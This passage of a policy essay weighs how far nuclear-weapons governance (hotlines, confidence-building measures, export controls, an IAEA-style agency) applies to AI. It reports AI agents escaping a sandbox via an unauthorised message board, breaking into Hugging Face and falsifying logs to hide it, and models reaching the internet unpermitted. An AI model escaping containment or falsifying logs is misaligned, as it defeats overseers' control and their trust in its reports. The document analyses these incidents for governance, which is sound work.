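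Some of the supporting claims are weak. Jones credits nuclear governance with preventing any further use of nuclear weapons, but deterrence and luck may explain much of that record. Jones also cites reports that AI experts trust non-governmental and international organisations more than companies, and sees this as an opening for nuclear specialists. But AI experts could easily trust such organisations in general without wanting advice from nuclear specialists.

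*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works and defends the comparison on more modest grounds. It argues that the analogy gives researchers concepts for thinking about strategy and warnings about approaches that failed, and makes radical proposals easier to discuss. A failed nuclear plan can be as useful for these purposes as a successful one.

### The February 2026 roundtable

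The Federation of American Scientists and the Future of Life Institute put the question to more than 60 people from government, think tanks, universities, industry and philanthropy at an event in Washington on 10 February 2026. Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat, and Representative Don Bacon, a Republican, also contributed. The Future of Life Institute helped pay for the event.

The participants found the nuclear comparison informative but incomplete. Several disliked how often Washington treats the Manhattan Project as the model for AI, because this obscures that private companies build most AI systems. A government that does not own the laboratories cannot rely on secrecy and direct orders. Participants also thought that policymakers often do not understand the models well enough to write precise rules for them.

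Ankit Panda, a nuclear specialist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, wrote a paper for the meeting about which lessons carry over from nuclear weapons to AI. One is that organisations can be as dangerous as their technology. Panda attributes the Cuban missile crisis largely to misperception, poor communication and bad incentives. By the same reasoning, an AI laboratory with a well-designed model could still cause a disaster by rushing its tests. Panda would also extend the reliability checks on nuclear staff to people who run sensitive AI systems.

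Panda draws a lesson for AI from the Soviet Union's first nuclear test, in August 1949. American aircraft collected radioactive traces, but analysts disagreed about whether these came from a weapon, and President Truman seems to have doubted well after 1949 that the Soviets had the bomb. A government could similarly fail to notice, or refuse to believe, that a rival had made a breakthrough in AI. This weakens any plan that relies on countries reacting quickly to such a breakthrough.

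The Federation drew five policy options from the discussion, without claiming that every participant supported them. Three concern AI inside nuclear forces. They would set clear limits on its part in launch decisions, create a special testing regime, and favour low-risk uses such as maintenance. The two broader options are to set up regular channels through which governments, AI developers and outside experts can share information and report incidents, and to build norms and confidence step by step instead of waiting for one comprehensive institution. Participants doubted that a copy of the IAEA would suit AI. They had met to find nuclear lessons but favoured the least ambitious ones, which suggests that they were not simply promoting their own field.

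The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) also held an event in 2026 on what the nuclear age can teach about governing AI. It was similarly cautious, presenting eight decades of experience as a source of "potential lessons" and treating where the parallels fail as equally important.

The proposals differ widely in how many governments would have to agree. Unofficial talks can begin with no agreement, and a hotline or a confidence-building measure needs only two willing governments. Export controls work only if the main suppliers cooperate. An agency with the right to inspect laboratories would need a treaty.

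### Hotlines and incident notification

During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between Washington and Moscow could take hours to arrive. The two governments installed a direct teleprinter link the next year. In 1971 they agreed to tell each other immediately about any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation, and in 1987 they agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. These offices exchange routine notices of events such as missile tests, which keeps the staff practised and the equipment tested in case of a crisis.

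An AI version would deal with accidents that look like attacks. Suppose an American company's AI agent broke into the control system of a Chinese power grid. China might have only minutes to decide whether the US government had ordered it, and a call could at least establish that the Americans were investigating too. Smaller incidents have already happened. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide it.

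In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which match closely except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. In November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that each country would use the AI channel to report serious incidents involving its own models, according to the Azerbaijani news agency Report. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* noted two important gaps in the plan, which are what counts as an incident and who would be at each end of the channel.

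The most detailed proposal comes from Karson and Koh, researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* proposes a voluntary channel between civilian agencies that would carry only technical facts. The State Department would lead for the United States because it already runs the US Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which has a diplomat as director and a military officer as deputy. For the AI channel, the deputy could come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that tests frontier models. China's foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI there. The two sides would exchange messages regularly, even when nothing had gone wrong.

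Hotlines with China have a poor record. Karson and Koh note that American calls went unanswered after the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after two military aircraft collided in 2001. The line between the two countries' defence ministries requires 48 hours' notice for a call. In The Straits Times, Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University explains that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leaders have agreed on a response, which can take days. Regular contact between technical staff might help, because factual notices are less sensitive than political messages, but it would not help if Chinese staff needed permission to send the notices too.

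Governments can also report only the incidents they know about. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, told VOA that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents. Karson and Koh agree that these systems are underdeveloped but would not wait for them. They also want to exclude hostile acts by governments from the channel. This is a sensible way to avoid quarrels but hard to apply, because nobody may know in the first hours of an incident whether a government was behind it.

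A false report is a more serious problem. If Moscow announced a missile test, American satellites could watch the missile. If Beijing said that an AI agent had acted on its own, Washington would find it much harder to check, and a government that had ordered an attack would have a strong reason to call it an accident. The channel is therefore most useful when neither side wants a fight and both fear being misunderstood, as was the case in many nuclear crises.

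### Confidence-building measures

Confidence-building measures, such as the advance notice of military exercises under the Vienna Document, make a rival's behaviour easier to predict without limiting its weapons. For frontier AI, governments might explain how they test models for dangerous abilities, how they contain them, and what they mean by terms such as "human control".

In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) propose limiting the official US-China dialogue to technical exchanges, at least for now. Experts would compare ways of testing AI systems for cyberattack skills, help with weapons, and errors that could damage critical infrastructure. Neither side would make its safety measures depend on the other's. The precedent they cite is the 2024 statement by Presidents Biden and Xi on human control of nuclear weapons. In their account,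 the two governments negotiated the timing and setting of the announcement, but each had its own reasons for the policy.

They also draw a practical lesson from the official AI talks in Geneva in May 2024. The United States sent technical experts, China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted into politics and trade. Nuclear diplomats could easily repeat China's mistake unless they bring engineers with them.

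Others want more from the dialogue. Chris McGuire, the former arms control official, has argued that it should aim for agreements that put some limits on China's AI development and modest limits on American capabilities. Triolo thinks the two governments could define red lines on issues such as AI-enabled cyber operations and model theft. MacCarthy and Schonander reply that the two sides should set red lines only after rebuilding some trust.

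Their approach is the easiest to start, but promises that each country would keep anyway do little to restrain either country. Such promises can still reduce misunderstanding if both sides mean the same thing by them, which is why Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control".

Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that cooperation may be easier where AI meets nuclear weapons than in other parts of either field. If that is right, nuclear experts should begin with incidents that affect nuclear forces and take on the rest of AI later, a narrower role than Jones has in mind.

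### Unofficial US-China talks

In the 1960s, American scientists at the unofficial Pugwash meetings argued to Soviet colleagues that missile defences would speed up the arms race. Soviet officials at first rejected the idea, but the two countries signed a treaty limiting such defences in 1972. Nobody can measure how much the meetings contributed to the treaty.

The best-established equivalent for AI is the Track 2 dialogue between the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing. It began in October 2019, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). The Chinese edition records 14 rounds by June 2026 and three reports on AI terminology from each side. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) attributes the dialogue's survival to mutual interest rather than trust, because both countries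 recognise that AI could lead to escalation neither intends.

The unofficial dialogue was particularly useful while official contact lapsed. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, finds it remarkable that the two governments went more than two years without an AI dialogue after the Geneva meeting. In September 2026, shortly before Trump and Xi met in Washington, two participants in the unofficial talks published proposals. Melanie Sisson of Brookings argued that only people should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or important infrastructure. Jiang proposed a military hotline for AI incidents. The leaders agreed on an incident channel that month, but such ideas were already circulating widely, so the timing alone is poor evidence of influence.

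Neither Brookings nor Tsinghua is a nuclear-risk organisation, so general foreign-policy institutes can evidently run these talks. The nuclear groups therefore need to offer something extra, such as retired negotiators or long-standing Chinese contacts. They can also bring weapons specialists and AI developers together. In April 2026 the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (CNS) gathered more than 100 experts on AI and weapons of mass destruction at Asilomar in California, including staff of frontier AI laboratories and officials from several foreign ministries, according to CNS (2026).

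### Supplier groups and export controls

Jones regards the Nuclear Suppliers Group as a parallel for AI. The main nuclear exporters formed the group in response to India's 1974 test of a nuclear device, which used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Members agree on guidelines for selling nuclear equipment and materials, and each government enforces them through its own export licences. The group has no founding treaty, but it complements the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

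Backovsky and Bryson, in *Going Nuclear?*, observe that American controls on advanced chips already resemble some controls on nuclear equipment. The United States has also tried to restrict the models themselves. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, it ordered Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to limit foreign access to two of its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by withdrawing Fable from the public altogether. The government later lifted the controls on Fable but still restricted Mythos to approved American users.

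The Soviet Union was a founding member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, because both superpowers wanted to keep the bomb from everyone else, whereas American chip controls are aimed at the other leading AI power. They have more in common with the Cold War embargo through which Western countries kept advanced technology from the Soviet bloc. Whatever their merits, the chip controls are unlikely to lead to cooperation with China, which sees many of them as an attempt to preserve American dominance.

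A closer parallel would be for Washington and Beijing to keep dangerous models away from terrorists and criminals. After the leaders' meeting in May 2026, Bessent described a planned protocol on best practices for doing this. It would be difficult because Chinese companies release almost all their models openly. MacCarthy and Schonander advise Washington not to press China to stop, because Beijing would suspect a plan to make its companies less competitive. They may be right about the diplomacy, but a supplier group that ignored open models would not block the easiest way for a terrorist to get a dangerous model.

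### An international agency for AI

In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan, which the Soviet Union rejected as an attempt to lock in America's lead. The IAEA came out of that failure and opened in 1957, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect only in 1970. A country that is behind is bound to be suspicious when the leading country proposes restraint, and Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Companies Could Learn Safety Lessons from the History of Nuclear Weapons* compares the Soviet reaction with China's response to recent calls for an AI slowdown.

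Calls for AI equivalents of nuclear agencies multiplied in 2023. UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a counterpart to the IAEA, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested a body like the commission that licenses American nuclear plants (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024). That October, in the Foreign Affairs article *The Path to AI Arms Control*, former secretary of state Henry Kissinger and the political scientist Graham Allison urged Washington and Beijing to begin talks promptly and envisaged an agency like the IAEA as a later result. Chatham House (2023), the British foreign-policy institute, had already objected that the nuclear model would not work well for AI.

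Backovsky and Bryson reply that the critics focus on the wrong part of the model, and are themselves more interested in why governments listen to the IAEA than in how it counts uranium. The agency's secretariat is independent enough to contradict powerful members. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, publicly disagreed with the United States about Iraq's weapons. The agency also has its own laboratories and helps countries use nuclear technology in medicine and agriculture, which gives them a reason to cooperate besides fear of the bomb.

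They contrast this with the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body founded in 2020. The first Trump administration insisted on terms under which the body would apply agreed principles and not develop norms or policy. Its steering committee then treated AI governance as outside its experts' remit. The experts chose their own projects with little guidance from the governments they were meant to advise. Bryson was one of those experts, so this is a participant's complaint, but it illustrates how little an agency can achieve without a clear mandate.

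Panda adds that the Non-Proliferation Treaty succeeded because it offered countries access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament in return for giving up nuclear weapons. An AI treaty would have to offer countries without frontier models something similar. This might include access to AI for health care or education, although the companies that own the models would have to agree or be made to provide it.

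Interest revived in 2026. Altman still often cites the IAEA when asked how to regulate AI, according to a *Foreign Affairs* essay that Minval Politika carried in Russian. Rim Country Gazette's *The Nuclear Threat Is Roaring Back, Thanks to Donald Trump* (2026) reports that Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, called for an AI treaty with inspections modelled on nuclear agreements. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the chemical weapons inspection agency, argued more generally in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026) that the world has governed global risks before and must now do the same for AI.

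China has proposed a "world AI cooperative organization", while a US-led coalition to shape AI rules was floated at a recent G7 meeting. Two rival bodies would be a poor substitute for an agency that both China and the US accepted. Kyle Chan of Brookings told AFP, in a report carried by The Straits Times, that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

Supporters can answer that early talks have value even when they fail. WWSG's *The time to negotiate rules for AI in nuclear weapons is now* notes that almost two decades passed between the American proposal of 1946 and the first test-ban treaty, and argues that the early efforts were still worthwhile because they gave governments practice in cooperating. That is true, but those decades also included the hydrogen bomb, the Cuban missile crisis and a huge growth in the American and Soviet arsenals.

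AI companies could copy one nuclear institution without waiting for diplomatic agreements. In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, Bhardwaj thinks they could learn a lot from the nuclear power industry. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experienced staff from one company to examine another's plants. The operators knew that a second accident anywhere could ruin them all, and AI companies may come to feel the same. But the nuclear operators also had a federal regulator that could shut down a plant. American AI companies have no such regulator, so a company could ignore findings it disliked.

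## The view that the nuclear model fits AI badly

Some of the sharpest critics of nuclear models for AI are nuclear specialists. Ankit Panda, who drew lessons from the nuclear age for the Washington roundtable, made the fullest case against these models with Christopher LaRoche, a fellow in the Carnegie Endowment's nuclear programme. Foreign Affairs published their essay, *The Trouble With the Nuclear-AI Analogy*, in September 2026, and Minval published it in Russian. They think nuclear history is a useful starting point but not a template for governing AI.

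Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, warned on behalf of Chatham House that the comparison was distorting the debate about regulation. But not all of the critics' arguments apply to every part of the nuclear model. For example, inspectors cannot weigh software, which is a good reason not to copy the IAEA but no reason to avoid a hotline.

### AI has no plutonium

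As Panda recalls in the paper for the Federation of American Scientists, scientists on the Manhattan Project knew before the first nuclear test that secrecy could not keep other countries from building a bomb. Governments therefore concentrated on controlling plutonium and enriched uranium, for which inspectors have thresholds. The IAEA calls these "significant quantities", roughly the amounts from which a country might make one bomb. Peace Research Center Prague (2024) gives them as 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms for uranium-235.

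Nobody can set such a figure for AI. Compute is the closest equivalent, but the amount needed to reach a given level of ability falls as researchers improve their methods. If it halved every year, a dangerous model that takes 100 units of compute to train today would take 12.5 in three years, and a treaty limit of 90 would no longer cover it. Negotiators could keep lowering the limit, but it would then cover more and more harmless work.

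Finished models are even harder to control. A thief can copy a model's files and leave the originals in place, whereas a stolen drum of uranium is missing from the store. Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, a Romanian account of the essay, adds that people can also adapt models. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that nobody can get elsewhere.

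Advanced chips come close to meeting that condition. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates their production and depends on machines from a single supplier, ASML. Horowitz and Kahn expect this concentration to be temporary, and cite reports of large-scale chip smuggling to China. They also suggest that chips might stop limiting the best models if adding compute no longer brought breakthroughs. Companies are not spending as if they expected that. The Federation's roundtable report puts investment in AI data centres at more than $400 billion, compared with less than $50 billion for the Manhattan Project.

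This argument is decisive against any plan to recall a model that people have already downloaded, but much weaker against limits on training the next one, because training still requires data centres full of scarce chips.

### Private companies build AI

Governments built the first nuclear weapons and still control them tightly, whereas private companies build most advanced AI. Panda and LaRoche point out that these companies have strong commercial motives and move faster than governments can regulate. An agreement between governments would therefore affect the technology only indirectly.

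But the contrast leaves out nuclear power, where private companies own many of the plants. The IAEA inspects privately owned reactors in Japan because the Japanese government accepted inspections by treaty and requires its utilities to comply. So private ownership does not rule out inspections, but it means that a government needs legal power over its own companies before it can promise a rival anything about them.

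In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, an article for War on the Rocks, Gibbons (2026) argues that the head of an AI company has personal power much like the US president's over nuclear weapons, and can release a model that could eventually help people harm millions. But voters choose the president, Congress can impeach the president, and officers can refuse an illegal order, while AI executives answer to investors and shareholders. Gibbons wants oversight that applies to every developer and does not depend on corporate goodwill.

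The comparison overstates the safeguards on nuclear weapons. Impeachment takes far longer than the minutes a president may have to decide, so in practice a bad order could be stopped only if someone refused to carry it out. Governments can also already restrain AI companies, as the US government's June order to Anthropic showed, but an order to one company is a poor substitute for rules that all of them know in advance.

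Gibbons also draws a useful lesson from nuclear experience. Members of Congress have proposed limiting the president's authority to use nuclear weapons first, so that more than one person would decide, as is already the case in some other nuclear-armed countries. A law could similarly prevent a single executive from releasing a dangerous model.

### Surety and wide distribution

The Pentagon uses the word "surety" for keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under control, so that nobody can steal them or launch them by accident. AI companies, by contrast, depend on getting their products to as many people as possible. Gibbons credits them with modest precautions, such as Anthropic's sharing Mythos 5 at first only with trusted users, who could use it to fix weaknesses in their software.

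The break-in at Hugging Face illustrates how difficult surety would be for AI agents, which, unlike warheads, can work together to escape. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents in a sandbox, an enclosed environment that was supposed to have no internet access. According to Gibbons, the agents set up an unauthorised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They formed teams, concluded that they could not complete their task inside the sandbox, and found a way out.

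Gibbons argues that if advanced models are as dangerous as some experts claim, they deserve the same surety as nuclear weapons, but doubts that this is possible. It is certainly impossible for an ordinary chatbot, because a model is useful only when people use it, while a warhead can deter an enemy without leaving its bunker.

Surety makes more sense for models that a company is still testing, because few outsiders need access to them. Nuclear practices such as requiring two people to approve a sensitive step could help at that stage. Gibbons proposes tighter sandboxes, strict guardrails on AI that improves itself and, if necessary, delays in releasing more capable models.

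### AI has many more uses

Panda and LaRoche also note that nuclear technology has relatively few uses, whereas AI is spreading into almost every part of the economy and security. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that AI is not a weapon. AI might make weapons of mass destruction easier to build, but so would training more physicists, and physics degrees are not regulated like weapons.

Horowitz and Kahn add that the value of nuclear weapons is binary, because even one old bomb transforms a country's position. The value of AI, they argue, rises gradually with its performance, so there is no obvious threshold for a treaty to set. They accept that superintelligence might change this by giving whoever built it a lasting advantage, but in 2025 they regarded the idea as vague and unproven.

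Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA at the University of Vienna, replies in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that the line between peaceful and military nuclear use was never so clear. Röhrlich observes that most proliferation crises have been disputes about where peaceful use ends. Iran's enrichment centrifuges, for example, can make fuel for a reactor or for a bomb. Governments had to negotiate the line, and they chose the rules they could agree on, which were not always the most reliable.

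If Röhrlich is right, the variety of AI's uses is a strong argument against one agency for all of AI, but not against a narrow agreement. For instance, governments could require tests of whether the most capable models can help someone develop biological weapons, without deciding what counts as acceptable AI in banking or medicine.

### AI has had no Hiroshima

The destruction of Hiroshima showed everyone what a nuclear weapon could do. AI has had no comparable event, and Panda and LaRoche think this makes it hard to win lasting public support for strict oversight. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all reported that models got out of test environments and onto the internet without permission. The reports alarmed officials in Washington, but the incidents were remote from most people's lives and caused no large-scale damage.

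There is also dispute over how AI could cause a disaster. *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, an early comment from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, objected that nobody had established a credible path by which AI could destroy the world. In the roundtable paper, Panda suggests that AI may never have a "Hiroshima moment" and may instead change warfare and politics over a longer period, as electricity and aviation did.

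Röhrlich thinks it is too simple to say that the shock of Hiroshima convinced leaders they had to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Several prominent figures of the early nuclear age believed that stopping the spread was impossible, and governments took more than a decade to create the IAEA.

Smaller scares have led to action too. The United States and the Soviet Union installed their hotline after a crisis in which neither used a nuclear weapon. The United States and China agreed on an AI incident channel about two months after the Hugging Face break-in, although the timing may be a coincidence. Without a disaster, an AI treaty on the scale of the Non-Proliferation Treaty is unlikely soon, but governments can still take modest steps. Panda and LaRoche themselves insist that the world must not wait for a disaster.

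### The nuclear record is worse than it looks

Supporters of the nuclear model point out that only nine countries have the bomb and that there has been no nuclear war. Panda and LaRoche give international institutions limited credit for either. Most of the countries that gave up on nuclear weapons had other reasons:

- South Korea and Taiwan yielded to American pressure, which came with promises of protection and access to markets.
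- Libya yielded to long American and British pressure.
- Sweden and Switzerland found the weapons too expensive.
- Argentina and Brazil became democracies and turned towards regional cooperation.
- South Africa built six warheads, then dismantled them as apartheid ended.
- Israeli air strikes destroyed the Iraqi and Syrian programmes.

India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea were determined to have nuclear weapons and got them. Even China and France did not join the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992.

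This account understates what the inspectors achieved. Israel bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981, but Iraq then expanded its secret weapons work until the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended it. The IAEA also checked that South Africa had dismantled its warheads. Pressure and inspections often worked together, so it is hard to say how much credit each deserves.

Panda and LaRoche are more persuasive about the role of luck. During the Cuban missile crisis, American officials planned to invade Cuba without knowing the full extent of the Soviet nuclear forces there. A Soviet submarine came close to firing a nuclear torpedo at American ships. When an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, the fighters sent to escort it home carried nuclear weapons.

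The current situation is little more encouraging. Perry World House finds that nuclear-armed states are investing in deterrence rather than cooperation. In March 2026, President Macron announced that France would enlarge its nuclear arsenal.

This argument weakens the nuclear specialists' authority more than the critics' other arguments do. If luck explains much of the record, the specialists' experience is a less reliable guide to what works. But they know a great deal about near misses, and that knowledge could help AI developers even if the treaties deserve little credit.

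Washington could press South Korea and Taiwan over nuclear weapons because it protected them, but it has no similar leverage over China, the country whose cooperation on AI matters most.

### A new Manhattan Project

In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to race for advanced AI. The following February the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons fears that such language is misdirecting policy when the government needs time to deal with the dangers.

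Gibbons recalls the letter of August 1939, written by the physicist Leo Szilard and signed by Albert Einstein, which warned President Roosevelt that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible and that Nazi Germany could be building them. Einstein later called signing it his greatest regret. By the time the United States learned that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, it had almost built its own. A government that hears alarming reports about a rival's AI could make the same mistake.

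*Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford, similarly argues that comparing AI to a nuclear attack risks reviving the all-or-nothing thinking behind some of the most dangerous moments of the arms race.

It is hard to tell how much the words matter. Companies would compete for customers, and armed forces for an advantage, whatever people called it. People who want to slow AI down also use nuclear comparisons, as hundreds of researchers did in 2023 when they ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside nuclear war. Gibbons's own warning comes from nuclear history, so the objection is to careless slogans rather than to learning from the past.

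### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Some writers have borrowed a Cold War theory rather than an institution. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) introduced the idea of "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", which Jones called provocative. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which both superpowers had second-strike capability.

Each country would spy on its rivals' most advanced AI projects. If a project seemed likely to give a rival a decisive advantage, the country would sabotage it, perhaps with a covert cyberattack on the training run. If that failed, it could threaten to bomb the data centres. Knowing this, no country would try for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues think sabotage is easy enough that the great powers are already in this position.

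An obvious weakness is that a government may not know when to act. A nuclear attack is unmistakable once it happens, but progress towards superintelligence may be gradual and invisible from outside. A government could wait too long for proof, or bomb a harmless data centre on suspicion. Iskander Rehman, in Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, asks more generally how useful nuclear analogies are for thinking about superintelligence.

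Sabotage might also only delay the work, since a company with backups can restart it elsewhere. Bombing a data centre in the United States or China would be an attack on a nuclear power. Rivals might not believe a threat to do this, and carrying it out could start the war that deterrence is supposed to prevent. Under this theory a country has to strike first, rather than threaten to retaliate as it does under mutual assured destruction, so the theory has more in common with Israel's attack on the Iraqi reactor.

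Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated some of these problems. They suggest that countries state in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and use inspections to distinguish ordinary projects from attempts at dominance. These measures would make the theory safer to put into practice, but countries that could agree on them would already have made considerable progress towards arms control.

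In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, Bloomberg columnist Andreas Kluth finds a better comparison for the AI race in another Cold War idea, the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other. The one who swerves loses, but if neither swerves, both crash. He explains Cold War stability itself roughly as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In that game, two players would both gain from cooperating, but each is tempted to betray the other. If they play repeatedly, they can settle into cooperation.

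The game of chicken describes the danger of an AI race better than it describes how the players think. A driver swerves only if the crash seems real, but President Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins". A leader who believes that sees AI as a prize and has little reason to slow down.

Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) concludes that traditional arms control is poorly suited to artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities). One of its alternatives is an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses. Horowitz and Kahn's objection would apply to this too, because a cartel must control something that outsiders cannot obtain elsewhere.

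### Governing AI at home first

In the podcast episode *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks, and should come first. They say the same was true of nuclear weapons. The United States did legislate at home first, passing the McMahon Act 11 years before the IAEA was founded.

The critics propose different alternatives. Gibbons wants rules that bind every developer. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists roundtable suggested making more use of existing corporate and tort law, under which people can sue a company that harms them. Horowitz and Kahn would update the bodies that already regulate medicines, aviation and telecommunications. Some of these bodies are international, so Horowitz and Kahn object to a new nuclear-style agency but not to international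 work in general.

Röhrlich warns that governments also use grand international plans to claim leadership. President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" proposal, which led to the IAEA, was partly an attempt to make nuclear technology respectable and draw attention away from its military uses.

But a national government may not want to restrain AI either. According to Gibbons, Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract because it would not drop its limits on using its models for autonomous weapons and surveillance. The Pentagon then labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which the courts found unlawful. National laws also do little about models that developers abroad release openly, and governments may hesitate to burden their own companies when a rival government does not burden its own.

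Haydn Belfield, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, has proposed a treaty that would allow only countries with adequate domestic AI regulation to own powerful chips, giving governments a reason to pass such laws. Panda and LaRoche count this among the plans that borrow too much from the nuclear regime. The treaty would also depend on the few countries that control the supply of chips, and China is unlikely to let them judge its laws.

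The United States and China agreed on their incident channel without waiting for new domestic laws, so other measures need not wait for them either. But the channel would work better with the reporting rules that Triolo wants, and an organisation may achieve more by helping legislators write those rules than by designing another international agency.

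## How much AI changes the risk of nuclear war

Nuclear-risk organisations have more reason to spend scarce money on the dangers of AI if AI makes nuclear war appreciably more likely. Nobody can measure the effect directly, and governments keep many of the relevant facts secret. The public evidence consists of scattered information about how armed forces use AI, the arguments of analysts and former officials, and experiments in which language models respond to simulated crises.

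### Where nuclear forces use AI now

Computers have helped to watch for nuclear attack since the 1950s. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a report for the Federation of American Scientists, describes an early American air-defence network that used computers to process radar data, and satellites in the 1970s that could automatically recognise the heat of a missile's exhaust. More recently, the Missile Defense Agency has experimented with using AI to track missiles in cluttered sensor data. But Hays, a former Pentagon adviser on space policy, finds that the United States has made no explicit policy decision to put AI at the critical decision points of nuclear command.

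Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and Michael Depp take a similar view. They told War on the Rocks in June 2026 that nuclear operations were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which was focusing on AI for planning, intelligence analysis and office work. Some nuclear work continued, such as using AI to protect command systems from cyberattack.

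The defence analyst Sarah Mineiro gave a different impression in a January 2025 debate at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank. According to the transcript, CSIS's *PONI Live Debate* (2025), she called it a fact that AI tools are already used in almost all of American nuclear command, which comprises more than 200 programmes, from radios to satellites. Much of the difference is about definitions. Mineiro's examples included AI that helps engineers design computer chips, and Scharre, who argued the other side, had no objection to that. Neither account covers the far more important question of how much of what a president would read in a crisis has passed through a neural network.

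Hays sorts possible uses of AI by risk, with maintenance schedules and training simulators at the low end. Medium-risk uses include software that prioritises messages for commanders, or that reroutes communications and accidentally cuts somebody out. High-risk uses include launching without human approval and assessing threats with models that nobody can check. Most publicly known American uses seem to be towards the lower end, but software that helps to interpret warning data would become riskier if officers came to depend on it.

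Russia has gone furthest with automation, although the technology is old. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* (Ford, 2026) describes the Soviet system Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", which was apparently designed to launch the remaining arsenal if sensors confirmed nuclear strikes on Soviet territory and the system lost contact with the General Staff. Ford, a former senior State Department official for arms control, believes Russia still has it in service. Chris McGuire said on ChinaTalk that Moscow wanted such a system because it did not trust its own people to carry out a launch order, a worry Washington does not share. Perimeter suggests that a government may automate retaliation if it fears losing its leaders or doubts its officers.

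Even less is publicly known about China. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese armed forces found none about nuclear decisions, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026). This is reassuring, but a secret programme would not appear in published requests. China also seems to be moving towards launching some of its weapons on warning of an attack, which would give it a reason to want faster warning software.

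### The case that the danger is overstated

The article in AI Frontiers argues that no government is likely to let a machine decide on nuclear war. Elected leaders would not let an AI choose a Supreme Court judge, let alone make the most important decision of their lives, and authoritarian leaders are even less willing to share power. Such a system would also face technical obstacles, because an enemy could manipulate the data it relied on and there has been no nuclear war for it to learn from.

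Armed forces also have less use for AI in nuclear war than in conventional war. During the 2026 war with Iran, American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in four weeks, and AI helped them find moving targets and check whether strikes had hit. Nuclear planners mostly choose large targets in advance. Ford agrees that more automated launch systems are unlikely, and regards the 2024 statement by Presidents Biden and Xi on human control as a promise that was easy to make.

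The article's argument is convincing about launch decisions, but nuclear-risk organisations worry more about what leaders read beforehand. A leader who believes a false report can act on it while following their own judgement, as the officers who prepared to board the Chinese ship did. The article dismisses the idea that a leader would blindly follow an AI's advice against their own judgement, which does not address this worry.

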